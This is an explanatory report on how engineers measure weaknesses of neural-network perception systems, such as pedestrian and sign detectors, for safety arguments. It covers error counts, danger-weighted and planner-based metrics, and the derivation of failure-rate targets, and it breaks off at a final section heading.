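# Safety metrics for deep neural networks: how weaknesses are measured and why a safety argument needs several metrics

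## Background: from a weakness to a number in a safety argument

Safety metrics for deep neural networks are numbers that measure how severe a known weakness is in a network, or how far engineers have reduced it. Neural networks now do work in which a mistake can injure someone, such as finding pedestrians in a car's camera images, but the established ways of showing that software is safe don't work well for them. Engineers therefore measure the weaknesses and use the results as evidence in a safety argument, which is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety argument is also called a safety case or an assurance case.

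### A network that looks for pedestrians

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. In the usual design, the final layer estimates a conditional probability, p(y | x), which is the probability of the answer y given the input x (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*). For a pedestrian detector, x is the grid of pixel values in one camera frame, and the answer is a set of boxes drawn on the frame, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

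People draw the correct boxes on a large collection of images, and an optimization procedure then adjusts the network's weights until it gives those labelled answers a high probability. The procedure works in many small steps to lower the sum of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over all the labelled images. A confident wrong answer adds a large amount to this sum, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

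A network's performance on the images used for this training is a poor guide to its performance on new ones, so engineers split the labelled data, usually into the three parts that Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*. The training set adjusts the weights, the validation set guides changes to the design, and the test set is used only once, when engineers plan no further changes. In practice the separation is imperfect. Willers and colleagues point out that video frames recorded a moment apart are nearly identical, and developers are tempted to keep adjusting a network until it does well on the test set. Placing such frames in different sets, or adjusting the network to suit the test set, makes it look better than it is.

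A network that detects pedestrians can miss a real pedestrian, which is a false negative, or report one where there is nobody, which is a false positive. If the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the network misses 50, its false negative rate is 5%. Missing someone on the road may lead to a collision, but false positives are dangerous too, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

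### Why tracing requirements to code does not work

Trust in conventional safety-critical software comes from traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the best-known version of this rule, which is in the aviation software standard DO-178C. For software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, every system requirement must be traceable through more detailed requirements to source code and test cases, and every piece of code must be traceable back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

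According to Aravantinos and Diehl, this chain breaks at the low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them with no further information. Nobody can write such requirements for "pedestrian". If engineers could break the problem down that far, they could program the solution themselves and would not need a network. Training also produces a large set of weight values, which is hardly code, and no single weight implements "detect a person carrying an umbrella".

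Testing also changes, because a conventional program should pass all its tests, whereas a network that recognizes pedestrians will always fail some. Somebody has to decide how often the network must pass and justify that rate. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, also names source code review and exhaustive coverage testing as methods that do not carry over directly from the car industry's safety standard. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists the adaptation of assurance frameworks among the main challenges, along with the representativeness of data and the limits of human comprehension.

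Zietsman attributes much of the problem to non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This is a problem for language models that choose their words partly at random, but less of a problem for a pedestrian detector with fixed weights, which normally returns the same boxes for the same image. The problem with the detector is that nobody can derive those boxes from a requirement.

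Several researchers have proposed other endpoints for the trace. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest that the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings should together replace low-level requirements. They note that if the requirement is to recognize obstacles in a town, every image in the collection traces to it, so the trace justifies nothing. They therefore suggest dividing "town" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and tracing each image to its part. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) suggests that the trace could end at the training examples, a human-readable model of the network, or a "safety cage" built around the network. Whichever endpoint engineers choose, they still need to measure how good it is.

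### From weakness to failure

To measure a network's weaknesses, engineers need to know what goes wrong and in what order. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) describe this sequence for highly automated driving (HAD) in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*. A trained network has lasting weaknesses, which they call insufficiencies. When a particular input triggers a weakness, the network makes an error, which is a wrong output that engineers can measure. Depending on the rest of the system and the situation, the error may cause a failure, which is a malfunction of the whole vehicle.

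Suppose engineers trained the pedestrian detector mostly on summer images. Its weakness is that it handles unfamiliar appearances badly. The triggering input is a person in a hooded winter coat against snow, the error is a missing bounding box, and the failure is that the car does not brake.

The chain can stop before the last step, so an error count does not measure the number of dangerous events. A second sensor may detect the person, or the error may not matter. Willers and colleagues imagine a car travelling at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. That miss will almost certainly have no effect on safety, yet common metrics count it the same as a miss right in front of the car. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a network misreads an unfamiliar road sign that orders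 drivers to stop, but the car still behaves correctly if the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop.

The second gap, at the other end of the chain, is that engineers cannot observe a weakness directly. They see only the errors it causes, and those appear only when the test data contain something that triggers them. A low error rate may mean that the weakness is slight, or that the test data lack the triggering conditions, such as people in snow. Every metric computed from test results has this ambiguity, and a larger test set of the same kind does not remove it.

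### Five weaknesses and four families of metrics

Sämann and colleagues sort the weaknesses into five groups. A lack of *generalization* means that accuracy drops on data unlike the training data. A network trained on European cities does worse in Asian ones, and a new camera lens or mounting angle can also reduce accuracy. A lack of *robustness* means that accuracy drops when something disturbs the input, such as dirt or a squashed insect on the lens. The disturbance can also be deliberate, such as a sticker whose pattern looks harmless to people but changes the network's output. These two groups overlap. The paper lists changed weather under generalization and raindrops under robustness, but rain can cause both.

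A network lacks *explainability* when engineers cannot establish rigorously which features of an image led to a decision. This matters even when the decisions are right. A detector that relies on only some parts of a pedestrian's body might do well in tests but fail when a parked car hides those parts. A network lacks *plausibility* when it reports pedestrians of impossible size or in physically impossible places. Misplaced confidence is also a form of this weakness, and modern networks tend to give their wrong answers high confidence scores. A network lacks *efficiency* when it needs too much time, memory or computation. A correct detection may then arrive too late for the car to brake, or the network may fill the car's computer and leave no room for a backup.

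This list is one of several. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that the field has no common taxonomy, and they adopt these five groups because they fit driving perception closely. They rate generalization and robustness as the critical risks. In their assessment, poor explainability is not directly hazardous but hides other faults, and implausible outputs matter more for security against attackers than for safety. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and do not come from accident data.

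To find out whether work on a weakness has succeeded, Sämann and colleagues propose four families of metrics:

- *Prediction quality metrics* compare the network's output with the labels. The false negative rate is one.
- *Efficiency metrics* record running time, the number of operations and the size of the model.
- *Safety metrics*, in their sense, draw on the network's internal structure, for example on heat maps that mark which pixels influenced a decision, or on maps of its uncertainty.
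- *Data metrics* describe the images themselves: how much of the intended range of conditions they cover, how accurate the labels are, how realistic any synthetic pictures look.

The metric families do not correspond one to one to the weaknesses. A prediction quality metric can measure robustness or generalization, depending on the test images. In 2020 the families were also very unevenly developed. The authors wrote that safety metrics, as they defined them, had hardly been researched, and they knew of no solid way to measure how well a data set covers its intended conditions.

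Their use of "safety metric" is awkward because it excludes the share of pedestrians missed in fog, which bears on safety more directly than most numbers. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by more than forty researchers, mostly from German industry and universities, uses the term more broadly, for any metric that shows how effectively a safety measure has dealt with a weakness. This report uses the broader sense from here on. A safety measure, also called a mechanism or a mitigation, is something engineers do about a weakness, such as adding foggy images to the training set or installing a monitor that flags doubtful outputs.

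### Where the weaknesses come from

Each of the five groups above names a property that the network lacks, but an engineer can know that a detector generalizes badly without knowing what to repair. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch therefore list fourteen "safety concerns", each of which names a source of weaknesses. The list revises the nine concerns that Willers and colleagues had published.

The concerns fall into four categories. The first is the open world, which keeps changing and which nobody can specify completely. When electric scooters appeared on the streets, for example, many data sets had no class for them, and a detector would generally identify the riders as pedestrians. The second is data preparation, including poor labels and leaks between training and test sets. The third is the network itself, including its brittleness under small input changes. The fourth is analysis and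 evaluation, which includes the metrics.

The main worry there is that an average can mislead in either direction. If the test weights every pedestrian equally, many harmless misses of distant pedestrians can make the detector look more dangerous than it is. If the test set consists mostly of large, unobstructed pedestrians, the average hides the hard cases and the detector looks safer than it is. Nobody can tell from the average alone which has happened.

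A safety argument needs both the list of sources and the five weaknesses. The sources are more useful for choosing a repair, because the same missed pedestrian can result from a bad label, a gap in the data or a sticker on a wall, and each needs a different fix. The five weaknesses describe what a test can reveal, so they are more useful for choosing a metric.

### A small safety argument

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a safety case as a justification that holds for a particular application in a defined environment. Engineers often draw it as a tree. The top claim splits into sub-claims, these split further where necessary, and every branch ends in evidence. Context and assumptions are noted at the side. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) provide patterns for such trees in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous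 Systems (AMLAS)*, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete case for a real pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system.

A much smaller one shows the principle. Its top claim is that the network detects pedestrians on town streets well enough for the emergency brake. Town streets are the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The table gives three sub-claims with a metric under each. The last column holds the acceptance thresholds, the values a metric must reach to count as sufficient evidence. These come from a worked example for stop signs in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which shows how to apply a recent standard on AI in road vehicles. A pedestrian detector would need its own thresholds.

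| Sub-claim | Metric under it | Threshold in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds pedestrians who are close enough to matter | Share of frames with a correct detection, within a set distance of the car | 95% of frames, within 80 metres |
| It still finds them in bad conditions | Detection score under graded rain, fog, glare, darkness and obstruction | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 throughout |
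| The data represent the operating domain | Share of the possible combinations of those conditions that the data include | Every viable combination |

A 95% detection rate for stop signs applies to single frames, and the car sees each sign in many frames as it approaches, so the rate may be less alarming than it sounds. Hawkins starts from the number of missed signs tolerable per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many detections the car's decision software needs and how much distance the car needs to stop. This reasoning is sound as long as the misses are scattered. If low sun blinds the camera for three seconds, the network misses the sign in every frame during that time, but the average over all frames barely changes.

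To limit false positives, the network must also report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames that don't contain one. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate would still produce a false detection about every three seconds. That rate is acceptable only if later software filters out brief detections, so the sub-claim about the network depends on another about the rest of the car.

The second row uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines misses, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. A single number is convenient, but Hawkins cautions that engineers must understand how these components combine and justify that a score of 0.90 satisfies the separate requirements on each. In the example, the chosen network scores above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Someone must then show what 0.5 corresponds to on a real foggy road.

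The first two rows depend on the third. The images in the example came from German roads, but the car was meant for British ones, so the engineers had to remove signs that do not exist in Britain. They also had too few pictures of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. Without this work, the first two metrics could have been just as high but meant much less.

### The claim to be tested

Even this small tree needs three metrics, and it does not yet cover confidence, explainability or computing time. Houben and colleagues reviewed methods ranging from the selection of training data to the compression of finished networks, and they observe that most safety measures address only one particular weakness. They conclude that a safety argument for a complex system will often have to rely on a variety of measures. An argument that does so will also need a variety of metrics, because each measure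 requires evidence that it worked.

The premise is a little too strong, because one mitigation can help with several problems. Abrecht and colleagues point out that combining camera data with another sensor can compensate for brittleness, stabilize detections that flicker from frame to frame, and improve estimates of uncertainty. A better reason for using several metrics, also found in their paper, is that fixing one weakness can do harm elsewhere, which an engineer who tracked only that weakness would miss. For example, training a network on manipulated images to harden it against attack may lower its accuracy on ordinary images or make it less robust to some other disturbances. Houben and colleagues report a similar conflict for compression, which makes a network faster but, if done naively, less robust.

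The conclusion also has limits. The survey cautions that the methods it reviews, and future extensions of them, are unlikely to make a system safe by themselves, because nobody can fully quantify the real world where the system has to work. A survey of methods also does not show how many measures are enough, or whether they fail independently. For example, fog can hide a pedestrian from the camera and at the same time confuse the monitor that should have raised the alarm.

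## Tests on labelled data: counting errors and weighting them by danger

The most direct way to measure a detector's errors is to compare its boxes with the labelled ones in a test set. The usual counts give every object the same weight, whatever its distance. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed metrics that weight each error by the danger it creates. These metrics reflect safety more closely, but they require assumptions about what the car does with the detector's output.

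### Precision, recall and average precision

Before engineers can count errors, they must decide which predicted box belongs to which real object. The standard test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box D shares with the true box G, divided by the total area the two cover:

IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. A prediction counts as a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a labelled object reaches a threshold. The threshold is a convention: Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, mention one well-known benchmark that uses 0.5 and another that uses 0.7. Any other prediction is a false positive (FP), and any labelled object without a matching prediction is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

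- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported objects that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found. It equals 1 minus the false negative rate.

Volk and colleagues give an example from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. The detector finds five of the nine road users in the scene and reports none that aren't there. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 5/9, about 56%. The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), combines precision P and recall R into one number, here 0.71.

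Both ratios depend on the cut-off, the confidence score below which engineers discard a box. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single cut-off, because it is the area under the curve of precision against recall for every cut-off. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes. These averages are convenient for comparing detectors, but a car drives with one cut-off, and they do not measure how many pedestrians the detector misses at that setting.

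### Why a higher overlap can be less safe

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 10 units wide and 20 high, an area of 200. One detector predicts a box of 8 by 20 that lies inside the true one. The overlap is 160 and the union 200, so the IoU is 0.8, but a strip of the pedestrian lies outside the predicted box. Another detector predicts a box of 20 by 25 that surrounds the true one. The overlap is 200 and the union 500, so the IoU is 0.4, although the box covers the whole pedestrian. With a threshold of 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct and the second as two errors, a false positive and a missed pedestrian.

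Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) make this point in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. They propose a different test, under which a detection is safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box. They use this definition to justify enlarging every predicted box before passing it to the rest of the car's software.

Cheng and colleagues' definition assumes that the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, never steers the car into a predicted box but keeps no margin around it, and so may drive through the uncovered strip. If the planner kept a margin wider than the strip, the box with an IoU of 0.8 would be safe too. Containment also has to be used with another metric, because a detector that drew one box around the entire image would always pass, even though the car could then never move.

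### Distance, time and severity

The simplest way to weight errors by danger is to use the object's distance. One published scheme weights each error by the inverse cube of that distance, so missing an object at 10 metres counts eight times as much as missing one at 20 metres. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that this treats a car behind the vehicle the same as one equally far in front.

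Time to collision accounts for motion. It is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 m/s gives two seconds. If the gap is growing, no collision is expected and the object is not counted.

The safety score of Volk and colleagues, which they first presented in 2020, adds the likely injury. It takes four steps:

1. Compute a basic quality score from the number of misses and false positives and the average IoU of the matched boxes.
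2. Predict where everyone will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. Mark each missed object that would come closer than a set safety distance.
3. Estimate the impact speed for each marked object and assign a factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. Multiply the quality score by the lowest factor.
4. Reduce the result further if the detector took long to notice objects that were already too close.

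In the KITTI scene with nine road users, one of the four missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, which the researchers had created by raising the speeds in the recording. This miss makes the factor 0 and therefore the whole score 0, even though precision was 100%. The score can also reverse a ranking by mAP. On the KITTI recordings, the detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). The drawback of multiplying by the worst case is that a detector scores 0 whether it missed one cyclist or everybody.

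A later metric from the same group covers lane detection as well, because a missed car matters more if the vehicle has also misjudged its lane. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, first convert time to collision (TTC), in seconds, into a criticality between 0 and 1:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.82 at two seconds and 0.01 at four. They add similar terms for near misses and for traffic behind the car, and they treat any pedestrian within about five or six metres as fully critical, because pedestrians can turn abruptly. They estimate severity from statistical models of real accidents, which for pedestrians use the vehicle's speed and the person's age. They then multiply criticality by severity to get each object's weight. In the final object score, the worst case counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one.

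A formula that favours the worse value then joins the object score to the lane score:

S = 1 − (((1 − S_object)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

With an object score of 0.2 and a perfect lane score of 1, S is about 0.30, while an ordinary average would be 0.60. S then falls if a missed object lies inside a wrongly detected lane, and rises slightly if correct lane detection keeps the car clear of the object.

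In one simulated scene, the detector misses a car that approaches an intersection from the left and later hits the vehicle. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because it does not weight errors by danger. The example is weaker evidence about real detectors, because the researchers generated the detections with a statistical sensor model instead of running a network.

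In both metrics, a score from 0.4 to 0.6 means a low probability of minor injuries, but this counts as "good" in the 2020 version and "bad" in EPSM. Anyone who needs an acceptance threshold therefore cannot simply take it from these verbal ratings.

There is no standard definition of which objects are "critical", or dangerous. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested common rules for identifying critical objects in simulated traffic and found F1 scores between about 0.09 and 0.35. Time to collision was almost always right when it flagged a pedestrian as critical, but it found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. A trained classifier reached about 0.94. However, the researchers built the correct answers partly from existing rules and partly from calculations of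 where each road user could move, so the classifier may mostly have learned those rules.

### Scoring the planner's reaction

Instead of choosing weights by hand, engineers can run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far its plans differ. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the best-known version, planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their planner is a neural network that assigns a probability to each position the car might occupy over the next four seconds. For each moment in that period, PKL compares the probabilities P that result from the true objects with the probabilities Q that result from the detections:

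D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all positions x, and adding the results for all the moments gives the PKL. A perfect detector scores 0.

In an example with only two positions, "stopped" and "driving on", the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 when a pedestrian is ahead. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this probability falls to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the missed pedestrian is far behind the car, the probabilities barely change and the divergence is close to 0. The planner has learned from recorded driving that distance and direction matter, so no one has to specify this.

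Philion and colleagues tested the metric on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They picked pairs of error sets that PKL and the data set's own detection score ranked in opposite order, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time, although some of their comments suggested that they had not understood the task. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues then used PKL to score every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL correlated somewhat with mAP, but responded differently to dense traffic, higher speeds, curves and intersections.

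PKL measures a change in behaviour, and a large change may be harmless. In the two-position example, a phantom pedestrian that makes the car stop unnecessarily scores 1.76, the same as missing a real one and driving into them. Li and Yang therefore measure how much an error weakens the planner's preference for the right action. In one example, a traffic cone stands beside the car's path. The planner assigns a penalty of 0 to driving on and 5 to hard braking, so it prefers driving on by 5 points. If the detector places the cone in the path, the penalty for driving on rises to 10, and the planner prefers braking by 5 points. The error has shifted the preference by 10 points in the wrong direction. The metric is the largest such shift across all the alternatives the planner considers.

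Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes that this metric and one of three others ranked differently. Where the other metric was PKL, the drivers preferred this metric's ranking in 61% of cases. As with the earlier survey, the answers show which errors people find dangerous, which may differ from the errors that cause crashes.

### Translating errors into braking

An engineer cannot compare a PKL of 1.76 with the limits of a car, because the number has no physical meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead express each error as the braking it would require, treating phantom objects and missed objects separately.

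For a phantom, they calculate in each frame how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it:

a = (v_car − v_phantom)² / (2(R − (v_car − v_phantom) · t))

R is the distance to the phantom and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For a car at 8 m/s and a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead, a is 64 / (2 × 22.6), or about 1.4 m/s². False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average braking multiplied by the time the phantom lasts:

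FSR = number of frames × time per frame × average a

One phantom in nuScenes lasted 24 frames of half a second each, with average braking of 1.46 m/s², so its FSR is 24 × 0.5 × 1.46, or about 17.5 m/s. Another required harder braking, 6.4 m/s², but lasted only three frames and scored 9.5 m/s. The metric thus scores long, mild braking higher than brief, hard braking, which is debatable if the main concern is rear-end collisions.

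FSR is better read as a ranking score than as a speed loss that would actually occur. Its highest value on nuScenes is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. Values get this high because the recorded car never slows down for the phantom, so the formula counts the same braking again in every frame.

For a missed object, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking required at any moment while the miss lasts:

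MDR = max over frames of a_brake

To find a_brake in each frame, Kaul and colleagues solve two equations. The first gives the time t_b in which braking removes the speed difference Δv that remains after the reaction time:

t_b = Δv / (a_brake + a_object)

The second requires the car to reach the object's position only at the end of that time, allowing for the object's own acceleration a_object. If the object keeps a steady speed, the formula reduces to the one for phantoms. A car travelling at 14 m/s that fails to detect a stationary vehicle must brake at 3.8 m/s² if the vehicle is 30 metres away and at 6.2 m/s² if it is 20 metres away. The metric is capped at 10 m/s², roughly the limit of emergency braking.

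The researchers applied both metrics to three detection systems on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, another public driving data set. They classed a miss as critical if its MDR was at least 4 m/s², and a phantom as critical if its FSR was at least 2.5 m/s. The table gives the results for cars, counting each object once regardless of how many frames the error lasted.

| Data set | System | Missed cars (critical) | Phantom cars (critical) | Total FSR (m/s) |
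|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 3,252 (696) | 36,239 (4,816) | 60,242 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 3,554 (764) | 40,172 (3,468) | 39,955 |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 3,865 (919) | 3,440 (454) | 4,723 |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 9,074 (2,024) | 56,614 (312) | 5,315 |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 8,162 (1,560) | 108,054 (372) | 12,025 |
| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 8,617 (1,827) | 7,490 (100) | 1,780 |

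On nuScenes, CenterPoint falsely detects more cars than AB3DMOT but causes less unnecessary braking, so counting false detections alone would rank the two in the wrong order. On Argoverse 2 their order reverses. BEVFusion, which combines laser scans with camera images, has by far the fewest false detections, but on nuScenes it has the most critical misses. Some of these differences may come from the confidence cut-off, which was 0.1 for all three systems although their confidence scores are not comparable.

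Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of errors fall below their criticality thresholds. Their detailed results give a wider range, from about 68% for trucks that BEVFusion missed on nuScenes to over 99% for cars that CenterPoint falsely detected on Argoverse 2. Most errors in these tests require little braking, so a raw error count greatly overstates the danger.

The exact share depends heavily on the filter that decides which objects the metrics score. It keeps an object only if the object and the car could meet within five seconds, and it ignores lanes and road edges. As a result, about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes are not in the car's path, and many are on the other side of the road. A stricter filter, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, cuts the critical misses on nuScenes, trucks included, from 2,946 to 47. That filter can overlook collisions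 that a later turn would cause, so the true number is uncertain. The researchers recommend using the metrics to find cases worth a closer look, but say the metrics cannot replace closed-loop safety tests.

### Checks against closed-loop driving

In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its detections, and its actions change what it encounters next. An error may lead to a crash, or the car may recover from it. Researchers compute the metrics above on recordings, where neither can happen, so they need to check whether better scores correlate with better driving.

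Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct check in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They drove the same simulated car over 36 busy urban routes with each of 16 detectors. They then correlated the detectors' scores with the number of collisions and with a driving score that combines route progress with penalties for crashes and traffic violations.

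| Metric | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.653 | 0.703 |

Weighting average precision by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study, but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The two metrics based on the planner predicted collisions less well than plain average precision. This weakens the argument that planner-based scores reflect safety more closely, although the study measured simple differences between paths and did not test PKL.

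The high correlations are only limited evidence that the metrics work. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each at two stages of training, and a metric that separates half-trained from fully trained detectors may fail to separate two good ones. All 16 were also tested with the same planner.

A newer test gives some support to using the planner to determine what matters. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at each location and check whether the planner's action would change. They use the resulting map to decide which parts of an image to process in high resolution. In 465 simulated drives, this method caused 3.07 unnecessary hard-braking events per drive, compared with 3.97 when the detector processed the whole image at that resolution. Preventable collisions fell from 1.1% to 0.4% of drives, but the difference is only about three drives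 and is not statistically significant. The experiment tested a way of directing a detector, so it supports danger-weighted metrics only indirectly.

Even a perfect detection metric could predict only some crashes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions it analysed to objects that the system had not detected. In 71% to 85% of the collisions, the system detected the object but then made an error in predicting its motion or planning around it.

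### Does every weighting assume a planner?

Li and Yang illustrate why the planner matters with two cars travelling at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that their detectors miss. One brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, while the other brakes harder and needs about 20. For the gentle car, the worst place to miss the obstacle is at 30 metres, where detection would only just have prevented the crash. At 20 metres it would have crashed anyway, yet distance weighting and PKL both rate the miss there as worse. The same error matters differently in each car, so no fixed table of weights can be right for both.

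Metrics that run no planner have the same problem. The formulas of Kaul and colleagues include a reaction time and a braking limit, and the containment test assumes a planner without a margin. Even the 80-metre limit in Hawkins's stop-sign example is a weighting that depends on how well the car brakes, with full weight inside the limit and none outside.

One response is to replace the individual planner with a general cost function that different planners can share. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) proposes learning from human driving a function that describes what any planner should try to avoid, then weighting each object by its influence on that cost. Li and Yang object that this method examines only the effect of small changes around the current situation, and a missed pedestrian is a large one. A shared cost function also cannot capture the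 difference between their two cars unless it includes each car's braking.

Li and Yang accept that the results depend on the planner, and they say engineers must first verify the planner, interpret the results only in connection with it, and never compare scores from different planners. How much the choice of planner matters will vary. Pham and colleagues took the regions that mattered to a planner for straight paths and used them for a planner that follows curves. The second planner chose the correct action in 94.6% to 97.1% of frames with those regions, compared with 97.1% to 98.5% with its own.

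For a safety argument, it is better to accept the metric's dependence on the planner. Unweighted recall also rests on an assumption, that every object matters equally, which is false for driving. A safety argument concerns one car in one operating domain, so a metric tied to that car's planner is relevant evidence. The drawback is that the planner's version becomes part of the evidence. If the manufacturer later softens the braking for comfort, engineers have to recalculate the metric, even though the detector hasn't changed.

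## Failure-rate targets: deriving them and testing them on data and in use

After weighting errors by danger, engineers still have to decide how many are acceptable. They start from a limit on how often the whole vehicle or aircraft may fail, and work out what share of that limit the network can use. They then have to show that the network stays within its share. A test on recorded data can show this only down to a certain failure rate. Crash records from driverless fleets cover far more driving, but they are for whole vehicles rather than the network alone.

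### From an aircraft hazard to a miss rate per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a failure-rate target for an emergency braking system on a taxiing aircraft. A neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. When the software confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The pilot has to watch for the signs anyway, so a missing alert counts as a minor hazard. Aviation guidance allows minor hazards an average probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

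An earlier assessment of the same system used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures behind it, to divide this allowance among the components. The share for signs that the network misses was 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The assessment assumed that an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so the limit for each sign is half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one unconfirmed sign in 5,000.

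The network gets several chances at each sign. Detection has to begin at a distance of up to 85 metres. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design allows for 12 images in this window, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. A failure therefore takes 7 or more misses. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and the misses are independent, then:

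P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which reduces the sum to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would leave about one sign in 20,000 unconfirmed.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. The earlier assessment used five confirmations and a permitted miss rate of 0.19, but by Pai's formula this combination fails about four times in 10,000, which is twice the limit. If a single detection were enough, the miss rate could be as high as 0.49, since 0.49¹² is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, but a single false detection would then also trigger an alert. A network that wrongly reported a sign in 1% of images would raise a false alert in about 11% of all 12-image windows, again assuming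 independence. Pai's derivation leaves out false detections, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### When misses come together

The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so misses tend to cluster, as in the earlier example of low sun and stop signs. The formula, however, treats the images as 12 separate chances. If misses always come together, 12 images give no better chance of detection than one, and the permitted miss rate per image is 2 × 10⁻⁴. For a system that needs just one detection, the permitted rate therefore ranges from 0.49 down to 0.0002, a factor of almost 2,500, depending only on how much the misses cluster.

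Even mild clustering of misses can push the system's failure rate far above the limit. Suppose low sun blinds the camera completely at 1% of signs, and the network misses the other signs in 9.1% of images, independently from image to image. Its overall miss rate is 10%, so it meets Pai's requirement for single images. But the system fails to confirm at least 1% of signs, which is fifty times the limit.

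Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to define the requirements and that engineers must verify the finished system on real, dependent image sequences. This argument holds only if they do that verification for the limit on whole encounters. The figure of 0.1 per image is a useful design target, but it is weak evidence that the aircraft meets its safety objective until someone has measured how the misses cluster.

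### What a test can establish

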